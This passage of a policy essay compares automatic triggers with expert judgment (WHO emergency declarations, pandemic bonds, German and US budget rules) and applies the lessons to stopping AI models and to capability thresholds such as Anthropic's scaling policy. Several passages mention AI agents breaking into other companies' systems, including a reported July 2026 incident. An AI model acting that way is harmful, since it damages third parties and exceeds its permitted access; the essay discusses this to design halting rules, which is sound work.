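These effects change how likely a danger must be to justify a stop. Suppose losing the model does a customer 1 unit of harm if backup staff can take over and 10 if they can't, and that there are enough backup staff for 50 of the model's 1,000 customers. Stopping the model for one customer does 1 unit of harm. Stopping it for all 1,000 at once does an average of 9.55 units of harm per customer. If a stop prevents 100 units of harm per customer when the danger is real, stopping the model for one customer is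 worthwhile once the danger is more than 1% likely, but stopping it for everyone is worthwhile only once the danger is more than 9.55% likely. A developer who based the threshold on one customer's losses would stop the model for everyone far too readily.

Staggering the stop would give customers time to adjust, but it could also leave dangerous copies of the model running for longer. The German grid needed only some of its solar panels to disconnect, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a dangerous flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. If a developer stops ten equal groups five minutes apart, starting immediately, the average copy runs for another 22.5 minutes. That may be acceptable for a model that has started giving poor advice, but not for agents that are breaking into other companies' systems. In that case, the developer could revoke all the agents' credentials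 at once and let the model keep answering hospital staff's questions for a while, provided its answers aren't dangerous too.

Developers could learn some of this in advance by switching the model off for a few willing customers for an hour and recording what else fails. But a small test would not reveal a shortage of backup staff or of competitors' computing power, because there is enough of both when only a few customers need them. To find those limits, a regulator would have to ask many companies which models they depend on and what they plan to use instead, then check how many are counting on the same replacement.

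## Leaving the call to experts: epidemic emergencies and the WHO

A cascading failure can black out a power grid in seconds, but an epidemic usually grows over days or weeks, so experts have time to meet and weigh the evidence. Governments let one person decide whether to raise an international alarm: the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The alarm warns nearly 200 countries that a disease may need a joint response, but each government decides for itself whether to restrict travel, spend money or close anything.

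### How the WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) legally defines a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition includes no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries.

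The country where the outbreak occurs has to report it first. Its government answers four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The rule resembles the two-of-four vote in a reactor, but here one government supplies all four answers and may prefer to say no. For a few diseases, including smallpox, a single case requires notification. The regulations therefore contain an automatic trigger, but only for notifying the WHO.

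The Director-General consults the affected government and normally asks an Emergency Committee, a group of experts chosen for that outbreak, whether the event meets the definition. The government can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee only advises the Director-General. In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. After a declaration, the WHO recommends measures, but governments don't have to follow them.

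### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

| Date | What happened | Cases reported by then |
|---|---|---|
| **West African Ebola** | | |
| 23 March 2014 | The WHO announces an outbreak in Guinea | 49 |
| 30 June 2014 | Ministers prepare for a crisis meeting in Ghana | 759 |
| 8 August 2014 | The WHO declares an emergency | 1,711 |
| **COVID-19** | | |
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China | 44 by 3 January |
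| 23 January 2020 | The committee ends two days of meetings, split on whether to declare | 584 |
| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an emergency | About 7,800 |

The Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but doctors did not identify the virus until March 2014. In June the charity Doctors Without Borders said the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Emergency Committee first met on 6 and 7 August, according to WHO (2014), and WHO declared an international emergency the next day. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

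The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent group that reviewed the WHO's response, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) reports that the panel could not at first explain why warnings from May to July had not led to an adequate response. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press partly explain why. Senior WHO staff discussed a declaration in early June, but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. In The Week's *Ebola crisis*, Ashish Jha, whose Harvard institute helped organise a second review, calls the delay the "most egregious failure" of the response.

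The COVID-19 committee met much sooner but split almost evenly. Members who opposed a declaration thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China. A week later there were about 13 times as many reported cases, partly because laboratories were catching up on earlier infections, and almost all members supported a declaration.

Another independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An automatic trigger for the alarm could have saved the week or so lost to the experts' hesitation, but not the several weeks lost to the governments' hesitation.

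### Why experts hesitate

WHO officials may reasonably hesitate to raise an alarm because it can hurt the country that asked for help. During the 2014 epidemic, many governments imposed travel restrictions that the WHO had not recommended, and the Ebola panel found that these harmed the affected countries politically, economically and socially. In CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015), the panel's chair says such bans make countries afraid to declare outbreaks and can keep supplies and health workers out. Another expert says that admitting to cholera makes you the "pariah of your region".

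Suppose an early alarm would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. If other governments follow the WHO's advice, a needless alarm does $100 million of damage, so under the earlier stopping rule, declaring an emergency is worthwhile once the danger is more than 1% likely. If they close their borders anyway and the damage is $1 billion, the danger has to be more than 10% likely before declaring is worthwhile. Governments that overreact to alarms therefore give the WHO a reason to wait longer before declaring an emergency.

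The WHO also risks overreacting itself. It declared swine flu an emergency on 25 April 2009 and a pandemic on 11 June. Most patients had a mild illness, and governments ended up with vaccine they didn't need. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. In 2011, reviewers reported finding no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, but criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret and for lacking a good measure of severity.

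The second complaint, that the WHO overreacted in 2009, is really about a rule. The WHO then used a six-phase scale for influenza, and the top phase depended on how widely the virus had spread, not how sick it made people. Some governments had signed contracts that automatically committed them to buy vaccines at that phase, so they had to buy even though officials could see that most cases were mild. The charge of overreaction also looks weaker now, because researchers later estimated that the virus had killed more than 280,000 people in its first year, compared with about 18,500 deaths confirmed by laboratories.

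### Four meetings over one outbreak

The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee met in October, when there were about 220 cases, and again in April 2019, when there were about 1,200. Both times it advised against declaring an emergency, mainly because the virus had not crossed a border. In June, infected people travelled to Uganda and died there, but the committee met a third time and again advised against a declaration. The WHO declared an emergency only after the fourth meeting, on 17 July, when there were about 2,500 cases and one had appeared in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda.

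After the third meeting, the acting chair explained that a declaration would gain little and could do a lot of harm, since it might lead to border closures and flight cancellations. Critics objected that usefulness isn't part of the legal definition of an emergency. Under the regulations, however, the Director-General must consider the risk of interference with international traffic, so the concern had a legal basis. But the committee had given the public two different explanations in nine months, first that the virus had not spread abroad and then that declaring an emergency would not help. Nobody outside the room could have predicted what would change its mind, whereas even a poor threshold would have told neighbouring countries when to expect a declaration.

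### Declaring first and meeting afterwards

On 14 May 2026, a laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in eastern Congo. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, when only ten cases had been confirmed, two of them in Uganda's capital, and 246 were suspected (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

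Tedros had little evidence, and he treated the gaps in it as a warning. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, four health workers had died, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other. Together, these facts suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed cases showed. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) notes that GeneXpert, a widely used testing machine, cannot detect this virus, so a count of positive tests could have been badly misleading.

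The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August and 11,613, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. It names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment when the outbreak began. Uganda did much better, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) credits its government with rapid control. These figures don't show how much worse the epidemic would have been with a later declaration, but declaring early was clearly not enough without people who could safely reach the patients.

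The virus had also been spreading before anyone identified it. According to WHO (2026), the presumed first patient fell ill on 25 April, 19 days before the laboratory confirmation. The decision to declare an emergency took another three days. An instant trigger could have saved only those three days, because it would have had no data to act on before the confirmation.

Other organisations had tied their own plans to the declaration. IPPS is the secretariat of a project to develop tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of an emergency, and its statement *Day Zero* (2026) announced that the 100 days had begun. One person's judgment had become an automatic trigger for others, as it had for the vaccine contracts in 2009. Such links speed up the response, but they also give the person deciding more to worry about if the alarm turns out to be false.

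Discretion can also make an emergency hard to end. The WHO declared one over the spread of polio in May 2014, and the committee is supposed to review it every three months. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* shows that the Director-General extended the recommendations again after the committee's 45th meeting, in May 2026. The spread of polio may well justify continued effort, but few people still treat an emergency as urgent after twelve years.

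### Why there is still no earlier alert

The Ebola panel complained that the Director-General had only a "binary decision", to declare an emergency or not, and recommended adding an intermediate alert. Chatham House's critical commentary *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) explains that the panel hoped this would prompt the Director-General to convene a committee earlier in a crisis. But the Director-General could already convene one without declaring an emergency, as later happened three times over Congo.

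The WHO passed the idea to a review committee for member states to discuss (WHO, 2015). It came up again in January 2020, when the divided COVID-19 committee asked for a more graded system, and after the pandemic, when governments negotiating changes to the regulations rejected an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency.

Governments had reasons to resist a lower alert level. It would cover more outbreaks, and a country named in an alert could expect some of the same travel bans as under a full emergency, on weaker evidence. Many governments also didn't want to give the WHO more influence over their borders. The 2009 influenza scale had already shown that extra levels help little if they measure the wrong thing.

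The amendments they did adopt, in June 2024, added a higher level instead. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries.
2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
4. It requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

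A high risk of meeting the first three conditions is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill. The conditions still contain no numbers. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but eleven countries, including the United States, rejected them, some only until their parliaments could approve the changes. Tedros considered whether the new level applied to the Bundibugyo outbreak and decided it did not.

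It would be hard to set a single case threshold that works for every disease. One case of smallpox would be a global emergency, while cholera infects hundreds of thousands of people a year. A published threshold would also give governments a reason to test less, so they could stay below it. Other parts of epidemic policy do use numerical thresholds, though, and their results can be compared with those of expert judgment.

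### Bonds that paid too late

In 2017 the World Bank sold "pandemic bonds". Investors received high interest, paid for largely by donor governments, but would lose some or all of their money to the affected countries if an epidemic met conditions in the contract. Because investors would bear the loss, they wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate, and bonds that relied on officials' judgment would have been hard to sell.

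For Ebola, the bonds would pay only if, among other conditions, at least 250 people died overall and at least 20 died in a second country. The 2018–20 outbreak in Congo killed more than 2,200 people, but only a few outside the country, so the bonds never paid for it. Specialists call this mismatch between what a contract measures and the actual loss "basis risk". The designers had the West African epidemic in mind, which killed thousands of people in each of three countries, and their rule fitted that epidemic better than the Congo outbreak. A separate cash fund, which allowed officials more discretion, sent money to Congo.

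The bonds did pay out for COVID-19, but slowly. The contract required at least 12 weeks of outbreak data, and then a test of whether cases were still growing fast enough in poorer countries. In early April 2020, growth fell just short of the threshold. The outbreak met the conditions on 17 April, 11 weeks after the WHO had declared an emergency, when the world had more than 2 million confirmed cases. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. The World Bank dropped plans for a second issue of the bonds.

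### Germany's emergency brake

On 3 March 2021, Germany's federal government and its 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake". An area would reverse its reopening if it had more than 100 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people in a week, for three days in a row. But each state had to put the agreement into effect, and several kept shops open for customers with a negative test or chose a higher threshold. Chancellor Angela Merkel complained about this on television. The states had agreed to the threshold when infections were lower, and hesitated once it required closures.

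In April, parliament made the brake automatic by federal law:

| New cases per 100,000 people in a week | What happened automatically |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | Limits on private meetings and a night-time curfew |
| More than 150 | Most non-essential shops closed to customers except for collecting orders |
| More than 165 | Schools stopped classroom teaching |

Restrictions began two days after an area had exceeded a threshold for three days, and ended two days after it had stayed below the threshold for five working days. The longer wait before reopening kept areas near the threshold from repeatedly imposing and lifting restrictions. The threshold of 165 came from political bargaining and had no particular medical meaning.

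The law made the states act alike, but it is much less clear that it reduced infections. The national figure was near its peak of about 170 when the law took effect, fell below 100 by mid-May, and was about 5 when the law expired at the end of June. But the rise in infections had already slowed in many places before the law took effect, vaccination was speeding up, and the weather was getting warmer. An official expert committee later found that Germany had collected too little data to separate the effects of individual measures. The trigger also relied on positive tests, so a district that tested less, as many did over Easter, looked safer than it was.

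Germany's constitutional court upheld the curfew, the contact limits and the school closures in November 2021. A fixed threshold can therefore survive a legal challenge even if it treats districts with 99 and 101 cases very differently. It probably helped that the law was set to expire after a short time unless parliament voted again to keep it.

### Staged alerts and hospital beds

From May 2020, Austin, Texas, used five stages of COVID-19 advice and restrictions, and moved between them mainly according to the average number of new COVID-19 patients its hospitals admitted each day. Admissions are harder to miss than positive tests, because very sick people go to hospital whether or not a city tests widely. But patients are admitted a week or more after infection, so the threshold has to be well below what the hospitals can handle.

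Suppose hospitals can cope with 100 admissions a day, and that new restrictions take 10 days to affect admissions. If T is the threshold, K the capacity, d the delay and g the time in which admissions double, the highest safe threshold is

T = K × 2^(−d/g)

If admissions double every 7 days, they will multiply by about 2.7 before the restrictions help, so the city has to act when they reach 37 a day. If a new variant makes them double every 3.5 days, they will multiply by about 7.2, and the threshold has to be 14 a day. A threshold that was right in one wave can be far too high in the next, so someone has to keep revising it.

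Researchers at the University of Texas helped set and update Austin's thresholds. In their simulations, triggers based on admissions kept intensive care units from overflowing with less time under strict restrictions than several alternatives. France's thresholds, based on how full intensive care was, tended to trigger restrictions too late. The simulations assumed that people would comply. Austin's actual death rate was less than half that of Texas as a whole, but its residents are younger and richer than average, so the alerts can't account for the whole difference.

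The city also lacked the power to enforce its highest stage. When admissions passed the threshold in December 2020, officials ordered restaurants to stop serving diners indoors late at night over the New Year holiday. The state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January.

### Would a number have done better?

A crude rule makes it possible to compare numbers with the WHO's judgment. Suppose the WHO had to declare an emergency as soon as an outbreak reached 500 reported cases, including suspected ones, in at least two countries:

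| Outbreak | The WHO declared | The rule would have fired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| West African Ebola | 8 August 2014 | By 30 June | At least 5 weeks earlier |
| Congo Ebola | 17 July 2019 | About 11 June | 5 weeks earlier |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | By 23 January | At least 1 week earlier |
| Bundibugyo | 17 May 2026 | By 20 May | Up to 3 days later |

The rule does better than the experts in three of the four outbreaks and nearly matches them in the fourth. But a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the figures, as the pandemic bonds' designers had done with West Africa. The rule would also fire constantly for cholera, measles and dengue, and governments would soon ignore it. Setting a different threshold for each known disease would reduce the false alarms, but a new disease, as COVID-19 was, would have no threshold.

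Expert judgment worked best in May 2026, when the numbers were small but the other signs were bad, and it could have worked as well for COVID-19. It failed worst in 2014 and 2019, when the virus was familiar, case counts were already high, and officials were thinking about the consequences of speaking up. A threshold would have helped most in those two cases. The bonds failed because their contract left no room for judgment. Congo's epidemic was obviously terrible, but nobody had the power to pay.

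An AI regulator would face a similar reporting problem, since it would depend on developers for early warnings as the WHO depends on governments. If the first company to report a dangerous behaviour had to halt its model while rivals whose models behaved the same way kept theirs running, companies would learn to report late. The regulator could reduce this penalty by requiring every developer of similar models to test for the behaviour as soon as one reports it.

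It should also avoid basing its trigger on the last incident. A trigger written after the OpenAI agents' attack in July 2026 would naturally require that an agent has broken into another company's systems. An agent that did all its damage inside its own company would never meet that condition, just as Congo's epidemic never met the requirement for deaths in a second country.

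## Keeping a trigger in force once it hurts: budget and debt rules

Germany's emergency brake expired after about ten weeks, but a limit on government borrowing has to last for decades, and the legislators it restrains can usually vote to remove it. Many countries have such limits anyway, because politicians gain popularity by raising spending or cutting taxes, while later taxpayers repay the debt.

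The American version is sequestration, the automatic cancellation of money Congress has already approved. If the budget deficit, the gap between spending and revenue, passes a threshold, the president must cut every eligible programme by roughly the same percentage. Legislators deliberately made the cuts crude. Phil Gramm, a senator who helped write the first such law, later said the aim was to force a compromise by threatening the cuts, never to make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). The threat works only if legislators believe the cuts will happen, but they know they can cancel the cuts.

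### The first trigger, 1985 to 1990

The US deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, or 5.1% of GDP. That December, the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act set annual deficit limits, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the law required automatic cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. It exempted Social Security pensions and many benefits for poor people, so everything else faced larger cuts. The exemptions also weakened the threat of cuts, because defenders of exempt programmes had little to lose if negotiations failed.

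The first cut took effect in 1986, but that July the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) struck down the mechanism behind it. Two budget offices estimated the deficit, and the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, then set the final figures for the cuts that the president had to carry out. The Court held that Congress could not give this job to an officer it could remove, because Congress would then control how the law was carried out. The judges also noted that the job required independent judgment. Somebody had to forecast the next year's economy, so the trigger was less automatic than it looked. The law had a fallback, but it required Congress to vote for the cuts, and the trigger was supposed to make that vote unnecessary.

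In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It also loosened the limits, raising the one for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponing a balanced budget until 1993. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, records what became of the cuts up to 1990. The last row adds the one that was due when Congress replaced the system:

| Budget year | Cut due | What happened |
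|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took effect in full |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | Lasted two months, until a budget deal replaced it |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced it to about $4.6 billion |
| 1991 | About $83 billion | Congress replaced the deficit limits |

The 1991 cut would have taken 34.7% from eligible defence programmes and 31.6% from other eligible programmes. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. Gramm could fairly say that the threat of the cut had forced a compromise. But in the three years when cuts were ordered, the actual deficit exceeded the limit by about $60 billion on average, and the 1991 cut was so large partly because the government was already far behind in meeting the limits.

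The law was also easy to game because it measured the deficit from a forecast made in August. Officials could improve the figure by delaying payments or selling assets without changing the government's long-term finances.

The replacement law, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, limited only what Congress directly controlled. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required that new tax and benefit laws not increase the deficit overall. A recession alone could no longer trigger a cut. One cut under this law took full effect, in April 1991, after Congress accidentally exceeded a cap. It took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts.

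### The cuts of 2013

Congress tried a larger threat in the Budget Control Act of 2011. It set new spending caps and told a committee from both parties to find further savings. If no law saving at least $1.2 trillion followed, automatic cuts would make up the difference. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) sets out the calculation. Officials subtracted 18% for the interest that the government would save and divided the rest over nine years:

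($1,200 billion × 0.82) / 9 ≈ $109.3 billion a year

The committee failed to agree. On 1 March 2013, after a two-month postponement, the president ordered cuts of $85 billion for the rest of the budget year. The order cut 7.8% from most defence programmes, 5.0% from most others that Congress funds annually, and 2% from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans (Zients, 2013, *Issuance of the Sequestration Order Pursuant To Section 251A*). Later adjustments reduced the total to about $80 billion (Bipartisan Policy Center, *How $85 Billion Became $80 Billion*).

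The aviation regulator began sending air traffic controllers home without pay on 21 April. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)* estimates that this delayed only 3% to 4% of flights. Even so, the Senate passed a remedy on 25 April, the House passed it the next day, and the controllers were back at full strength on 27 April. Congress let the agency transfer up to $253 million from other accounts, about 0.3% of the cuts originally ordered. About 57,000 children lost their places in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, because of the same cuts, and Congress passed no comparable remedy for them that spring.

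For later years, the trigger lowered the spending caps, and Congress raised them again in four deals. These totals come from amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019):

| Deal | Budget years | Increase in the caps |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | About $62 billion |
| 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | $80 billion |
| 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | $296 billion |
| 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | $321 billion |

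Each deal made the next one harder to avoid. The 2018 deal raised the caps for only two years, so without another deal they would have fallen by $126 billion, or 10%, in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

### Two cuts to Medicare

The 2% Medicare cut is still in force. Congress suspended it in May 2020, during the pandemic, extended the suspension three times, and brought the full cut back in July 2022. The Medicare cut is part of a wider set of automatic cuts that Congress has extended ten times, now into 2033. OMB expects these cuts to save about $38 billion in 2027.

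They have lasted partly because extending them counts as a saving in official forecasts, so legislators can use an extension to offset the cost of something else. They are also no longer a trigger in the usual sense, since they now happen every year whatever the deficit is.

A second Medicare rule, adopted in 1997, cut doctors' fees if total spending on their services grew faster than a target. It reduced fees by 4.8% in 2002. Between 2003 and April 2014, Congress passed 17 laws overriding it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015).

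The overrides made the next cut larger. The original rule limited changes in any one year to 7%, but from 2006 each override provided that fees would return to the formula's level all at once when it expired. If a formula calls for a 5% cut every year and Congress cancels six in a row, returning to the formula takes a cut of

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Officials projected cuts to doctors' Medicare fees of 27.4% for 2012 and 26.5% for 2013. Hardly anyone expected these cuts to happen, but official forecasts had to assume that they would, so abolishing the rule looked very expensive. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion in February 2013, mainly because doctors' services had cost less than expected. The American Medical Association's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust* reports that the Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal in April 2015,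 on the eve of a 21% cut.

### A trigger that has never fired

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, known as PAYGO, revived the rule that new tax and benefit laws must not increase the deficit overall. OMB keeps two running totals of what these laws cost, averaged over five and ten years. When Congress finishes its annual session, if either total shows a cost for the coming year, the president must order cuts to cover the larger one.

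No president has ever ordered the spending cuts required by the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act (PAYGO). The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) calculates that by the end of 2025, Congress had excluded or erased about $12 trillion in costs from the five-year scorecard and $17 trillion from the ten-year one. PAYGO's emergency exemption accounts for only $2.1 trillion of the five-year figure. Congress excluded another $4.7 trillion by writing special exemptions into new laws, and erased $4.9 trillion after the Office of Management and Budget had recorded it.

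The tax act of July 2025 was the largest test of PAYGO. *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) put the act's cost at $3.4 trillion over ten years, which would require a cut of $415 billion in 2026. But PAYGO limits Medicare cuts to 4%, or $45 billion, and exempts so much other spending that eliminating every other eligible programme would have saved only about $120 billion more. Together, these cuts would have made up only 40% of the required amount.

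Republicans had passed the tax act through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate approve budget bills. Including an exemption from PAYGO might have broken the rules for such a bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* explains. Congress therefore needed a separate law, which usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The minority party could have used this to demand something in return, but Congress put the exemption in the law that ended a 42-day government shutdown on 12 November 2025, so voting against it also meant voting to prolong the shutdown. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) reported that the balance was zero and no cut was required.

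Congress had already used delay in a similar way. A December 2022 law moved two years of accumulated costs to 2025, and another law erased them in December 2024 (Lynch, 2026).

### Europe's escape clauses

European Union rules require member countries to keep deficits below 3% of GDP and debt below 60%. Finance ministers from the member countries decide whether to punish a government that exceeds the limits, and each minister's own government may need leniency later. The ministers have never fined a country for an excessive deficit. In 2016 they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

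In March 2020 the EU used an escape clause that let every government exceed the usual limits during the pandemic. It later extended the clause to the end of 2023 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Revised rules took effect in 2024, but within a year the European Commission proposed an exemption for defence. Countries that ask for it can exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. By late 2025, 16 of the 27 members had received it.

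Germany's "debt brake" has been in its constitution since 2009. It limits the federal deficit to 0.35% of GDP, adjusted for the state of the economy. Parliament suspended the limit from 2020 to 2023, citing emergencies. In November 2023, the constitutional court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund.

Changing Germany's debt brake requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. In March 2025 the chambers exempted most defence spending above 1% of GDP and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. The outgoing lower house voted after an election but before the new members took their seats, because parties that opposed the plan would hold more than a third of the new house. The two-thirds requirement had made the limit hard to change, but it also gave politicians a reason to hurry while they still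 had the votes.

### Switzerland's debt brake

Swiss voters approved a debt brake in 2001 with about 85% in favour, and it has applied since 2003. It caps ordinary federal spending at

G = R × (Y* / Y)

where G is the spending limit, R is expected revenue, Y is the economy's actual output and Y* is its normal output. Suppose normal revenue is 80 billion francs and a recession reduces output and revenue by 3%. Revenue is then 77.6 billion, but the fraction rises to 1/0.97, so the government can still spend 80 billion. In a boom, the same formula requires it to save. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings limits had no such adjustment, so a recession that reduced tax revenue would also have increased the cuts.

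If the government misses its limit, it has to make up the difference in later years. For exceptional events, a majority of all members of both chambers can allow extra spending, but the government normally has to recover that money within six years. Federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019.

The pandemic strained this arrangement. Parliament gave the government until 2035 to recover the extra spending but didn't cancel the obligation. In June 2024 the upper chamber also rejected a plan to exempt 15 billion francs for the army and Ukraine from the limit.

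It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the rule. Switzerland is rich, its debt was already modest, and the voters who approved the debt brake so overwhelmingly might have elected careful governments anyway.

### Why some triggers last

The size of each cut seems to matter most to whether a rule lasts. Congress can change any of the American rules with an ordinary law, so the difficulty of repeal can't explain why only some lasted. The two Medicare rules are the best comparison because both reduced what doctors received. A steady 2% cut has survived for more than a decade, while Congress repeatedly blocked cuts of 20% or more. But weak enforcement also makes cuts larger, as it did under the doctors' formula, so size doesn't explain why Congress started overriding that formula when the cuts were still small.

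How visible the victims are helps explain which cuts Congress reverses first. Delayed passengers, who included members of Congress, got relief in less than a week, while poor families waited much longer. But the 2% cut to doctors' payments has lasted, even though doctors are well organised and certainly notice it, so visibility alone is not enough to get a cut reversed.

Making a rule hard to repeal helps, though less than one might expect. Germany's two-thirds requirement protected its debt brake for 16 years, but the politicians who wanted to change it acted at a moment when they had the votes. In the United States, the 60-vote requirement in the Senate did not protect PAYGO once an exemption from it was part of a bill that had to pass.

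An escape clause helps keep a rule in force if using it creates an obligation. The Swiss have to recover the money they spend in an emergency, but Congress can erase a PAYGO balance without having to make it up later. The escape clause alone did little to protect PAYGO, because Congress avoided far larger sums by other means.

These are only a few cases, and the explanations overlap. The Swiss rule makes gradual corrections, has strong public support and is hard to escape, so we can't tell from its record which of these keeps it in force.

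### When suspending the rule is right

Counting suspensions can make a rule look worse than it is. No legislator in 2011 could have written a sensible exception for COVID-19, and cutting payments to hospitals in the spring of 2020 to satisfy a budget formula would have been foolish. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund found that roughly nine in ten countries with deficit limits exceeded them in 2020, so a lack of discipline can't explain every breach. The same researchers found that once countries exceed their debt limits, they struggle to get back under them.

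The more useful questions are therefore what caused the suspension and whether the rule came back. Congress did not cause the pandemic, and it later restored the Medicare cut. But it chose to pass the 2025 tax act, the kind of decision PAYGO was written to restrain, and it restored nothing after the exemption. Europe's defence exemption is harder to judge. Russia's invasion was a real emergency, but soldiers and weapons need funding every year, so governments may find it hard to return to the old limits in 2028.

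Budget rules can change what governments do even when governments often break them. The economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter studied 23 national budget rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments complied in only about half of the years, yet their budgets moved towards the limits after the rules took effect. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that the EU's 3% deficit limit made very large deficits less common. Surpluses also became less common, apparently because governments treated the limit partly as a target.

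The American caps may have had a similar effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) notes that nearly $2 trillion of spending was exempt from them over ten years. Even so, annual spending from 2012 to 2019 stayed below what forecasters had projected before the 2011 law. After inflation, it fell by 17% between 2011 and 2018, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (2019). The caps don't fully explain the lower spending, because spending had peaked just after a recession and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were winding down.

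The effect of PAYGO is even harder to measure. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, says in *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* that the law has stopped many expensive bills from reaching a vote. That is plausible, but nobody can count the bills legislators decided not to propose. Congress has now cancelled every cut for 15 years, so the threat of cuts has probably become less convincing.

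A rule for halting AI could fail in the same way as the doctors' formula. Suppose a developer postpones a required pause because customers depend on the model, and then keeps adding customers. Each postponement makes the eventual pause more disruptive, which gives the developer a better excuse to postpone it again. The rule could forbid new customers as soon as a pause is overdue, so that the disruption at least stops growing. When the danger is developing slowly, the rule could also begin with restrictions small enough that people will let them take effect, but there is no time for this when a model is already causing serious harm.

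## Capability thresholds that would halt AI development

Several AI companies have promised to hold back any model that becomes too capable for its safeguards. Such an if-then commitment has four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and a pause if those safeguards aren't ready. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model that could help a novice obtain a weapon. The developer has to keep determined users from getting this help and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. A developer who can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when tests show the capability is near.

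Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer, helped develop the idea that year and later led the policy's most important revision. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI.

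### How the trigger became less automatic

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could help people make weapons. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while a model still needed six times as much "effective compute" (a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms) to reach a threshold.

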